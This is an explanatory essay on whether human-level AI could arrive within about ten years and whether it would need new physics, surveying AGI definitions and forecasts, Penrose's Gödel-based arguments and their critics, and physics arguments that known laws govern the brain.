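# Could human-level AI arrive soon, and would it need new physics?

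## What the two questions ask

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, at least as well. Most computer programs do one job, such as playing chess or checking spelling. A general system could move from a contract to a proof to an unfamiliar piece of software, learning whatever it needed along the way, as a capable office worker does. Machines with something like human intelligence have been an aim of AI research since the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched the field, and OpenAI, a leading AI company, includes AGI in its mission statement.

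Two questions about AGI depend on each other. The first is whether it could arrive within about ten years, by the end of 2036 or so. The second is whether it needs new physical principles, meaning either undiscovered laws of nature or known ones that present computers don't use. Nearly all AI runs on digital chips, and the companies that build it are betting that more and better chips, with better programs, will be enough. Roger Penrose (1990), a mathematical physicist at the University of Oxford, is the best-known dissenter. He thinks that conscious thought depends on a physical process that no computer can imitate and that physics does not yet describe. If he is right, AGI requires a discovery in fundamental physics first, and its arrival within ten years looks very unlikely.

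### How the definition moves the date

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Gubrud meant systems that rival the brain "in complexity and speed", while Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, speaks of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this definition is not really general, because it takes humans as the measure and leaves out physical tasks such as walking.

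Anyone who measures AI against humans still has to decide which tasks and which humans to use. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a DeepMind proposal, grades systems on two scales. Breadth is either narrow or general. Performance is measured against adults who have the skill in question: a "Competent" system is at least as good as the 50th percentile, an "Expert" one the 90th, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats everybody. A Competent AGI reaches at least the median on most cognitive tasks and may be far better at some of them. Morris and colleagues think this level fits most older definitions, including Legg's. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", two levels higher, at Exceptional. So two companies using different definitions could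 agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

The charter's definition also changes whom the machine has to match. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a single well-educated adult as the standard for "human-level" AI. It distinguishes this from "economy-level" AI, which would need the specialised know-how of every trade, something no human has. Burnell and colleagues use a broader sample, adults with at least a secondary education, and compare a system with them on each of ten cognitive faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They look for strength in all ten. A system that beats the median in every faculty matches at least half the sample across the board, but one that excels in nine and is poor at learning has a serious weakness, however high its average.

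The wording of a question can shift forecasts of human-level AI by decades. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked when unaided machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast from 1,714 answers was a 50% chance by 2047. Another asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast from 774 answers was a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupations question came after questions about particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, and thinking about real jobs may make people more cautious. The word "occupation" may also bring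 manual work to mind. The tasks wording implied a chance of between 10% and 50% by 2036, and the occupations wording implied just under 10%. These forecasts are three years old and a poor guide to what researchers expect now, but a gap between the two questions also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey.

The word "every" also makes the standard hard to meet. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an earlier survey that used an easier one, machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. A set of machines that managed 95% of those tasks would meet the easier standard but not the stricter one, and the last 5% might take decades.

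Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several rival definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only when AGI was defined by task performance. It failed on DeepMind's levels, on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of psychological tests, and on a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result under the economic definition was undetermined without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the answer does depend on the definition. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia nor Greg Brockman of OpenAI named a definition when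 they announced in September 2026 that AGI was here.

The plain sense of "human-level AI" is the most useful for the question of timing. It means a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, which comes closest to DeepMind's Competent level. It excludes physical skills such as plumbing, and it concerns what a system could do, whether or not employers use it.

### Capability and consciousness

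Penrose uses "intelligence" in a different sense, one that requires consciousness. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) quotes him from a debate with the philosopher Emanuele Severino, published in 2022. He argues that in ordinary usage intelligence requires understanding, and understanding requires some awareness, so an intelligent entity "would have to be conscious". He prefers to call what present AI has "artificial cleverness", according to *Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong* (Meyer, 2026). Someone who uses the word this way can accept all of a machine's test results and still deny that it is intelligent.

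What a system can do (its capability) is a separate question from whether it has any experiences (its consciousness). Morris and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI, partly because scientists have no agreed way to detect it in a machine. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi go further and argue that even understanding does not require consciousness. They treat meaning as a structure that a system can track without experiencing anything, much as a definition in algebra has consequences that hold before any mathematician has thought of them. A defender of Penrose could grant all this and reply that tracking a structure is not what people ordinarily mean by "understand". That part of the dispute is about the meaning of a word and does not affect when AGI might arrive.

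A theory of consciousness implies a limit on what AI can do only if we also assume that a lack of consciousness must show in behaviour. The philosopher John Searle rejects that assumption. He accepts that a computer could in principle simulate a working brain, and denies only that the simulation would understand anything. His view therefore doesn't rule out AGI as engineers define it.

Penrose's theory matters here because he does hold the premise. He thinks computation cannot properly simulate even the outward signs of consciousness, so an unconscious robot should give itself away under long enough questioning. He bases this on an argument from Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. In *Between The Motion And The Act*, a review of Penrose's second book on the subject, the philosopher Maudlin (1995) replies that computers could in principle produce at least the behaviour. A person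 can take in only questions of limited length, and only so many of them in a lifetime, so a computer with a big enough table of prepared answers could give exactly the replies Penrose would give, without understanding anything. Maudlin admits that nobody could build such a table, because the number of possible conversations is astronomically large. His argument shows that no finite conversation is logically beyond computers, but it leaves open whether a machine of practical size could give the same replies.

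### What "computable" means

The claim that a brain does something no computer can do requires an exact definition of "can". In the 1930s the British mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised computer, the Turing machine, which follows a fixed program one simple step at a time and never runs out of memory. A quantity or an answer is computable if some Turing machine can work it out to any desired accuracy. Turing machines can compute anything that laptops, data centres and the neural networks running on them can. Faster chips do more computation in a day, but they don't change what is computable.

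Some well-defined problems lie outside that boundary. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later.

Turing showed that no cleverer method works in every case either. Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop; if H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. So D halts on P's text exactly when P does not halt on its own text. If P is D itself, then D halts on its own text exactly when it does not. This is a contradiction,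 so H cannot exist.

Such a result is much stronger than a finding that some calculation needs vast computing resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that a Turing machine could compute some functions that would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply, but no computer anyone could ever build could compute a non-computable function.

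Non-computable physics would be a physical process that no Turing machine could reproduce, even with unlimited time. It need not be random or mysterious. In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, Penrose (1996) imagines a toy universe that evolves according to the answers to a non-computable problem. Its whole future is mathematically fixed, but no computer could calculate it. Penrose does not suggest that the real universe works this way. He sees no non-computable process in any existing physical theory, but expects to find one in a theory that physicists have yet to write.

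### Three things "new physical principles" can mean

Penrose claims that undiscovered physical laws are at work in the brain. Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and smaller things, allows a particle to be in several states at once (superposition). Large objects never appear that way, and Penrose thinks the present account of how many possibilities become one outcome is a stopgap. In Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017), he said that the brain must exploit the place where quantum mechanics "goes wrong". He does not think intelligence has to be biological. In an interview with Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, he said that people who knew how to harness the missing physics might build a genuinely intelligent device, though not through computing.

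If the brain uses an unknown physical law, that would block AGI on ordinary chips only if two further conditions hold. The law must be non-computable, since a computer could simulate a computable law once somebody had written it down. The brain's use of the law must also make a difference to what people can do. Maudlin gives an example of how the second condition might fail. He imagines a super-mathematician who finds out whether every whole number is the sum of four squares by checking all infinitely many of them. No Turing machine can do that, but a computer can still find that the answer is yes through an ordinary proof. Likewise, a brain could run on physics that no computer can imitate, and a computer could still produce everything that brain produces by other means.

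A more modest claim is that brains exploit known quantum physics and ordinary chips do not. Transistors depend on quantum mechanics too, but the circuits built from them treat each bit as either 0 or 1, whereas a brain that kept superpositions alive in its cells might process many possibilities together. Such a brain would need no new physics and would still not go beyond computation because, as Penrose himself stresses, quantum computers involve no change in physics and perform no non-computable actions. An ordinary computer could simulate them in principle, though it might take impractically long. A report of quantum effects in living cells therefore supports the modest claim, but does not by itself support the idea that thought goes beyond computation.

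Engineers also use "new principles" to mean unconventional hardware. An analogue chip computes with continuously varying voltages or currents instead of bits, and a quantum processor computes with superpositions. Both rely on known physics, and engineers are interested in them because they could be faster or use less electricity. If ordinary chips turned out to be too slow or use too much power for AGI, such hardware could determine when AGI arrived, but it doesn't affect whether a computer could have human-level abilities at all.

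### How each answer limits the other

Only a requirement for undiscovered physics ties the two questions tightly together. Write N for "AGI needs undiscovered physics" and S for "AGI arrives by 2036". Then

P(S) = P(S | N) × P(N) + P(S | not N) × P(not N).

P(S | N), the probability that human-level AI arrives soon if it needs new physics, has to be small. Within ten years, physicists would have to find the law, confirm it, locate it in the brain or some other usable material, and give engineers what they need to apply it. Penrose wrote in the 1990s that the theory he wanted was "something for the distant future". If P(S | N) is close to zero, P(S) can be at most about 1 − P(N). Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI needs new physics cannot consistently give early AGI much more than a 70% chance.

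The constraint is stronger in the other direction. If a system running on ordinary chips reaches AGI, N is false. That would show that the capabilities do not need exotic physics, but not that the system is conscious or that the brain does not use such physics.

| Case | An observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| AGI by 2036, without new physics | A system on ordinary digital chips beats the median adult in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties |
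| AGI by 2036, with new physics | Within a few years physicists find a non-computable process, and a device that harnesses it succeeds at tasks where ordinary chips had stopped improving |
| AGI later, without new physics | Progress slows when developers run short of power, money or data, and picks up again wherever they can get more |
| AGI later, with new physics | Experiments find brain cells using a process that no program can reproduce, and machines without it stay stuck on the same tasks however much computing power they get |

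The absence of AGI by 2036 would be weak evidence for new physics. Electricity could run short, investors could lose patience, or nobody might find the right training method, and none of these involves the laws of nature. A failure would count in favour of N only if every program still lacked the same human ability long after shortages of power, money and ideas had stopped explaining why.

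## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds do what computers cannot

Penrose's case against thinking computers starts from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof so explicit that a machine can check every step. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is an example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial.

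Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system F that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write a statement about whole numbers, G(F), that is true but that F cannot prove. He built G(F) to be equivalent to the claim that F does not prove G(F). If F did prove G(F), it would also prove that a proof of G(F) exists, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. F would then prove both G(F) and its denial, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G(F), which makes G(F) true. Under a condition slightly stronger than consistency, F cannot disprove G(F) either. Gödel's second theorem is that F cannot prove its own consistency, which follows because G(F) is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent.

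Mathematicians can often prove what a given system cannot. The Harvard philosopher Koellner (2018) describes the standard way to do this in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. A stronger system, which also deals with sets of whole numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A still stronger one proves the consistency of that system, and so on. Anyone who trusts the whole series can, for each system in it, prove something that system cannot. This can seem to show that such a person could do the same for every possible system, including one that captured the person's own reasoning.

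### The same result for computer programs

Penrose prefers to state the theorem in terms of programs that halt or run for ever. All the programs that take one whole number as input can be numbered, and C_q(n) is program number q running on the number n. Another program, A, is meant to establish that other computations never halt. Given a pair of numbers (q, n), A halts if it establishes that C_q(n) runs for ever; otherwise it may go on indefinitely. A is sound if, whenever it halts on (q, n), C_q(n) never halts.

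1. Give A the same number twice. Its run on (n, n) depends on a single number, so this procedure is itself a program with one input and has a place in the numbering. Call its number k. For every n, C_k(n) is then the same computation as A running on (n, n).
2. Let n be k. C_k(k) is the same computation as A running on (k, k).
3. Suppose A halts on (k, k). Since A is sound, C_k(k) never halts. But C_k(k) is the very computation that has just halted, which is a contradiction.
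4. So A never halts on (k, k), and C_k(k), being the same computation, never halts either.

C_k(k) runs for ever, but A never halts to certify that it does. A programmer could add this one fact to A, but the enlarged program would fail to certify another computation that runs for ever, at a different k. The Stanford logician Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, a review of Penrose's 1994 book, finds several logical slips in Penrose's wider discussion but none in this theorem. The theorem is close to a general form of Gödel's result that Stephen Kleene established in 1943.

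The derivation is quite easy and assumes only that A is sound. A program can prove "if A is sound, then C_k(k) never halts" as well as a person can, even when the program is A itself, provided it includes some arithmetic. Concluding that C_k(k) never halts also requires justification for believing that A is sound.

### What Lucas and Penrose concluded

The philosopher John Lucas made the argument famous in a 1961 paper, "Minds, Machines and Gödel". He claimed that "the human mind is not a Turing machine", in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Lucas thought he could find the Gödel statement of any machine proposed as a model of his mind and see that the statement was true, though the machine could not prove it.

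Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at much greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He had come to it long before. In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) recalls learning the theorem in a logic course at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953, when he was close to believing that minds are computers, and changing his mind because of it. Where Lucas wrote about his own mind, Penrose writes about the methods that mathematicians share. His argument has three premises:

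1. Some algorithm A captures every method by which mathematicians can establish that a computation never halts.
2. A is sound.
3. Mathematicians can know both of these things.

If all three are true, mathematicians can use the derivation to establish that C_k(k) never halts. A cannot establish this, so A does not capture all their methods after all.

The contradiction shows that at least one premise is false, and Penrose rejects the first. But the argument strictly proves only that mathematicians are not using an algorithm they can know to be sound. Several of his critics, including Maudlin, accept this weaker conclusion. They think a computer could still do everything mathematicians do, as long as the mathematicians could not verify that its algorithm was sound.

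### Human error

Turing considered the argument in the 1940s and doubted that human reasoning is sound, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky later did. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. As examples of mistaken reasoning, critics of Penrose cite Alfred Kempe's faulty proof that four colours are enough for any map and Gottlob Frege's theory of sets, which turned out to contain a contradiction.

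Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, given time, and that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would be undermined too. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, the philosopher Chalmers (1995) criticises the argument but also declines to rely on human error. He finds it hard to believe what would follow if error were the only answer to the argument: no sound program could duplicate some parts of human arithmetic, and people would need to be unsound to recognise Gödel statements as true.

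If the argument applies to ideal mathematicians rather than real ones, though, real mathematicians might still be computers that only approximate the ideal. Penrose sees this and asks how mere computers could even strive towards a standard that lies beyond computation.

An ordinary computer can approach a non-computable ideal by running a program that corrects itself. Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems*, studies programs that may withdraw earlier answers. One example involves Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers. Suppose a program declares every such equation unsolvable, searches for solutions, and withdraws a declaration whenever it finds one. It eventually gets every equation right, because it withdraws each false declaration and keeps each true one, but nobody could tell at any given moment which of its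 answers were final. No program can list exactly the unsolvable equations without ever taking an answer back.

Savelyev also proves versions of both of Gödel's theorems for these programs, so people who believe the mind is computational can't avoid Gödel's limits by allowing for correctable errors. If computable processes produce everything humanity will ever settle on in arithmetic, and the result is reliable, it will still leave out some true statement, which may be disappointing but isn't a contradiction.

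### A program too complex to check

Most critics attack the third premise instead. Maudlin imagines a computer that simulates every particle in Penrose's brain. An attached program feeds mathematical questions to the simulated ears and waits for the simulated voice to announce that some computation will never halt. The simulation and the attached program together form one program that outputs claims about other programs, so Gödel's theorem could in principle apply to it. But Penrose could not read its code in a lifetime, let alone prove it sound. The code contains no mathematical axioms to inspect, only a description of a brain and the rules by which its particles move. A bigger brain would not help Penrose, because simulating it would take a new, longer program.

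Chalmers points out that a person would be relying on outside evidence if he argued that his own reasoning is sound, that scientists have found the program F to be an accurate copy of it, and that F is therefore sound. A contradiction arises only if the system can establish its own soundness from its own resources. If part of the case comes from a brain scan and a physics textbook, the person is using more than F provides, and Gödel's theorem does not forbid that.

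Penrose had anticipated some of this in 1989. He wrote that mathematicians break every proof into simple and obvious steps rather than submit to obscure rules they could never understand. The Cambridge philosopher Butterfield replies in *An undefended flank* that a mathematician may insist on perfectly clear proofs even if the program that describes the brain that found them is far too complicated to survey.

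In his 1996 reply, Penrose also argues from evolution. Human mathematicians can settle questions that go beyond the usual axioms of set theory, and he finds it very unlikely that natural selection gave our ancestors an algorithm with such powers, since nothing in their lives called for them. He thinks it more plausible that evolution favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding. But a general capacity might also be computational, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that such an algorithm was unlikely to evolve. Penrose concedes that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible.

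Penrose also argues that engineers who built a robot mathematician might not understand the finished program, but would know the procedures that produced it, such as training a neural network in a simulated environment. From those procedures, he argues, one could construct a formal system that contains everything the robot can establish, and the robot could then apply Gödel's theorem to that system. This answers the objection that nobody could identify the program, but it does less to show that the system is sound. Engineers today know exactly how they train a neural network and still cannot guarantee that all its answers will be true. Penrose argues at length that the robots could filter out their errors, but somebody would also have to show that the filter was sound.

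It can be hard to tell whether even a short, fully readable system is consistent. In 2018, Koellner gave the example of Peano arithmetic with one added axiom, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. This system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, and nobody knew at the time whether the hypothesis was true. An ideal mathematician might do better, but to assume that one can always tell which systems are consistent is to assume an ability no computer has, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

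In *Computing the thinkable*, a 1990 commentary, Chalmers suggests that it feels obvious that people can see the truth of Gödel statements because we simply have faith in the consistency of the systems we use. A programmer could build the same faith into a machine, which would then accept the Gödel statement of Peano arithmetic as readily as people do. Repeating the step does not separate people from machines either, because the later steps require ever more elaborate ways of counting beyond infinity, and Chalmers thinks humans run out of these just as machines do.

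### What Gödel himself concluded

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are Diophantine problems that no human proof could settle. He allowed that both might be true.

To prove this, let K be everything an ideal human mathematician could prove, and assume that K contains only truths. If a machine could produce exactly K, then K would be the output of a consistent formal system, and by the incompleteness theorem it would omit some true statement. K would also omit the denial of that statement, since the denial is false. So the ideal mathematician could neither prove nor disprove the statement. Penrose's first premise can therefore be true, provided that some questions are permanently unanswerable.

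Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he did not think he had proved it. He allowed that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might find it. In that case they would either not know its exact specification or not know that it worked correctly.

Koellner uses later results to show how exact this judgement was. He works in a formal theory of proof and truth whose assumptions deliberately favour Penrose's side. Its ideal mathematician knows every logical truth, follows every implication, proves nothing false, and, whenever it proves something, knows that it is provable. These assumptions imply Gödel's either-or conclusion. They also imply that there is no particular Turing machine which the ideal mathematician knows to be its equal. But William Reinhardt proved that the theory is consistent with some machine being the mathematician's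 equal, and Timothy Carlson proved that the mathematician could even know that some machine is its equal, without knowing which one.

These results are a stronger objection to the Lucas argument than a challenge to a single premise would be. If the machine's existence is consistent with the assumptions, no reasoning from those assumptions can rule it out. Rescuing the argument would require a new assumption about human proof, and Koellner could not find one in what Lucas or Penrose had written.

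### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require mathematicians to know which algorithm they are. Many of its first reviewers overlooked it. In Penrose's shorthand, "I am F" means that the formal system F contains every method of proof open to humans. A mathematician who does not know whether this is true can still reason about what would follow:

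1. Suppose I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the present supposition the new axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. So the Gödel statement G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, using only methods open to humans. F contains those methods and F′ contains the supposition, so F′ can prove G(F′).
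5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other system.

This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to inspect the program F, so the program's complexity no longer matters. Chalmers thought it avoided the obvious flaws of earlier versions, and he looked for a deeper one. He concluded that the problem comes from the mathematician's certainty that their own reasoning is sound, and has nothing to do with computers.

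To show this he considers any reasoner that can do basic arithmetic and reflect on its own beliefs, whether or not a computer could imitate it. Gödel's method can be used to construct a statement H that is equivalent to "the reasoner does not believe H". If the reasoner believed H, it would also believe that it believed H, which contradicts H. The reasoner can work this out for itself. If it is also certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe H. That conclusion is equivalent to H, so it now believes H, and its beliefs are inconsistent. None of this requires the reasoner to be a machine, and a mind running on exotic physics would reach the same contradiction. The contradiction in Penrose's argument therefore gives no special reason to reject the supposition "I am F".

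Penrose answers that a reasoner can safely trust itself if it only asserts that particular computations never halt. Chalmers's H is not a statement of that kind, so the paradox does not arise. Penrose is right about this, and such a reasoner is consistent, but his own argument appears to need more. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, rebuilds it line by line and finds two assumptions about human proof: whatever is provable is true, and whatever one has proved one can also prove to be provable. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that a theory with both assumptions, stated without restriction, is inconsistent. Limiting the assumptions to statements of arithmetic removes the inconsistency, but it also removes the justification for steps that involve "I am F", which is not a statement of arithmetic.

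Logicians have since tried to rescue the argument with more refined theories of truth. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, reconstructs it in a theory called DTK, in which statements about truth and provability may refer to themselves without paradox, and finds it invalid there. Gödel's either-or conclusion is still provable, but the theory can neither prove nor refute either half of it, even with stronger assumptions about provability. Corradini and Galvan, in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, reply that the two steps Koellner faults are legitimate if one reads the formulas as being about arithmetic, but they still judge the argument partly inconclusive. Stern devised a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only by exploiting what he calls a pathological feature of the theory.

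Logicians widely agree that the arguments of 1961 and 1989 fail, and that the second argument, as Penrose gave it, does not establish its conclusion, though they still differ over exactly where the second argument goes wrong. This verdict does not simply reflect a prior belief in thinking machines. Feferman considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, partly because mathematicians find proofs through insight and not by mechanical search, but he still said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view.

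### From a non-computable mind to new physics

Suppose the logicians are wrong and mathematicians can do something that no computer can. Penrose argues that known physical theories must then be incomplete. He holds that these theories are computable, so a large enough computer could simulate everything they govern. If they completely governed a mathematician's brain, a computer could simulate the mathematician, proofs included, which would contradict the assumption. He looks for the missing physics in the way quantum possibilities become a single outcome, an idea that later became part of Orch OR, his theory of consciousness with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff.

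The physicist Collins (2001), in *On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms*, rejects this reasoning. A Turing machine receives its whole input at the start and then runs without further input. Researchers, however, ask questions as they work, and an intelligent program would too. To apply Turing's theorem, one must convert this interactive program into one that needs no further input. Collins imagines doing this by recording the answers to the program's questions and playing them back. But the theorem requires the program to reason about an exact copy of the system it belongs to, and that system now includes the recording. This changes the problem, so the program may ask different questions, and the recorded answers may no longer fit.

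This difficulty looks avoidable, though Collins considers it unsolvable. One could also simulate the people who answer the questions, as Penrose suggests for the environment in general, and then no recording would be necessary. A standard method based on Kleene's recursion theorem also lets one write a program that has access to its own complete code. The problem of soundness would remain. A simulated seminar of mathematicians can apply Gödel's theorem to itself only if its members can prove that the whole simulation is sound, and they are no better placed to do that than Maudlin's Penrose.

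Maudlin finds a different gap in the argument, an ambiguity in the word "computational". A computer can calculate where the planets will be, even though the planets do not calculate anything as they go round the Sun. Similarly, the particles in a mathematician's brain might obey computable laws even if she is not following any algorithm when she understands a proof. He thinks Gödel's theorem shows, at most, that mathematical understanding is more than following rules known to be sound. That would not rule out a computer simulating the mathematician's brain.

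To argue from logic to physics, Penrose needs minds and computers to behave differently, and Maudlin's table of prepared answers was meant to show that logic doesn't guarantee any difference. Penrose finds this objection unreasonable because astronomical data are also finite, yet people still accept them as evidence about the laws of motion. He adds that the table would have to be exponentially larger than the person it imitated, and that somebody with real understanding would have to fill in the correct answers. But these points turn the claim that no computer could do what a mathematician does into a claim about computers of reasonable size, and Gödel's theorem gives no estimate of how large a program has to be.

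A mind that no computer could simulate would not necessarily require new physical laws. Gödel thought the brain was a finite machine, and took a mind that surpassed machines to be evidence that the mind is more than the brain. Known physics also leaves other possibilities. A truly random quantum process will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program can generate, although the sequence would not help decide which programs halt. Existing equations in physics might also turn out to allow more useful non-computable behaviour. And if new non-computable laws did govern electrons, their effects might average out before they reached the level of nerve cells, as Chalmers noted in 1990.

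Derivations like the one about C_k(k) also work for machines more powerful than computers, which is awkward for Penrose's programme. A computer could, in theory, be given an oracle, a device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts. No ordinary computer can imitate the resulting machine, but it has a blind spot about machines with the same device. Machines with stronger oracles have similar blind spots. Penrose accepts that his argument would rule out all of these machines as models of the mind. Discovering a non-computable law would therefore not be enough, because the law would have to escape every extension of the argument, and he admits that this leads into very obscure parts of logic. A less sympathetic reader may distrust an argument that would exclude almost any mechanism one could describe precisely.

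The argument's relevance to AI depends on whether it is about ideal mathematicians or living ones. The ideal mathematician in Koellner's formal theory knows logical truths with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. AGI only has to match living people, who make mistakes, get tired and prove a finite number of theorems before they die. Penrose also expects a machine without understanding to fall short of living people, but that is a prediction about performance, which Gödel's theorem cannot settle. Researchers can test it by examining the proofs that machines produce.

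## Whether known physical laws allow a computer to match a brain

The failure of the Gödel arguments does not show that a computer could match a mind. It only removes one reason for thinking that none could. The positive case comes from physics:

1. The brain is a physical object, and whatever a person says or does results from physical events in the brain and the rest of the body.
2. Physicists already know the laws that govern matter under the conditions inside a living head.
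3. A computer can work out what those laws imply, as accurately as the job requires.
4. Therefore some program could respond to the world as a human brain does.

*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985), a founding paper of quantum computing, treats two machines as equivalent if no experiment could statistically distinguish their outputs when they are given the same inputs. By that standard, a program matches a brain if it gives each possible reply as often as the brain would. Requiring the program to predict a person's exact words would not be sensible, because quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for what atoms will do.

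AGI requires much less than matching a brain. A system could be as good at law or geometry as most people are without resembling anybody's brain. So the argument establishes more than AGI requires if it works, and engineers might still reach AGI by another route if it doesn't.

Gödel would have rejected the first premise, since he thought the mind was more than the brain. Penrose accepts it, but he thinks there is an undiscovered, non-computable physical law, which would contradict the other two premises.

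### Which laws operate in the brain

The physicist Carroll (2021) gives the fullest defence of the second premise in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. He argues that the Core Theory completely describes the particles and forces at work in everyday life, including those in brains. This theory combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's account of gravity for all but the strongest gravitational fields. Carroll does not think it explains psychology, and he expects physicists to discover more particles, but he claims those particles will make no difference to how brains or everyday objects behave.

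A quantum field theory comes with an estimate of the range of energies over which it is accurate. Older theories often failed where nobody had tested them, and Newton's law of gravity included no estimate of where it would fail, so astronomers had to find out by measuring the orbit of Mercury. In a quantum field theory, physicists choose an energy Λ, the cutoff, above which they don't claim to know the physics. Whatever happens above Λ can affect events at a much lower energy E in only two ways. It can shift constants that physicists measure anyway, such as the mass of the electron, or it can add corrections that shrink in proportion to E/Λ or some higher power of it.

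Accelerators have tested collisions between individual particles up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. It takes 13.6 electronvolts to pull the electron out of a hydrogen atom and 3.6 to break a bond between two carbon atoms. For a process at 10 electronvolts, E/Λ is one part in ten billion. The estimate assumes that the corrections don't have extremely large coefficients, which experiments also support. *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) likewise notes that physicists have tested the Core Theory under far more extreme conditions than chemistry or biology involves, and predicts that they will add to it without discarding its core.

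An undiscovered particle could take part in thinking only if it pushed electrons or nuclei around. In quantum field theory, any interaction that lets a particle X scatter off an electron also lets an electron and its antiparticle annihilate to produce an X and an anti-X. Colliders would therefore make such particles, and physicists could detect them even if they left no tracks. The Z boson, for instance, would have an extra way to decay and would live for a shorter time. Physicists express the measured result as a number of neutrino types, 2.984 ± 0.008, which the three known types account for. This rules out any unknown particle that is lighter than about half a Z boson and interacts at least as strongly as a neutrino. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, only about one hits an atom.

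Colliders could have missed heavier particles, but these would have to be rare, or their total mass would exceed that of dark matter. If each had a mass of 10¹¹ electronvolts, there could be about three per litre. Carroll also considers an unknown force, which experiments limit to less than the strength of gravity if its range is above a tenth of a millimetre. The gravity between objects the size of a brain is already negligible. A new force with a range of one micrometre, which is smaller than most cells, could be a billion times stronger than gravity and still have only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

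Carroll lists some ways he could be wrong. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain produced it but a cantaloupe made of the same particles did not. There might be non-physical influences. Or the collapse of quantum states, which standard theory treats as random, might follow some hidden rule, as Penrose proposes. Carroll replies that anyone who proposes one of these should specify how the equations change, which is fair but doesn't refute Penrose. Colliders test high energies in a few particles at a time. Penrose expects quantum mechanics to fail when a large enough mass is in two places at once, whatever its energy, so collider data provide very little evidence about his proposal. Carroll assumes quantum mechanics, so his argument can't also be evidence that it holds in this case.

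A more philosophical doubt is whether large things depend wholly on small ones. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) points out that people formed this belief by looking at ordinary objects, such as cloth woven from threads, and that it may not hold at the far smaller scales of quantum field theory. But the paper accepts that the belief has worked well down to the size of atoms, and the argument about brains doesn't need it to hold much below that scale.

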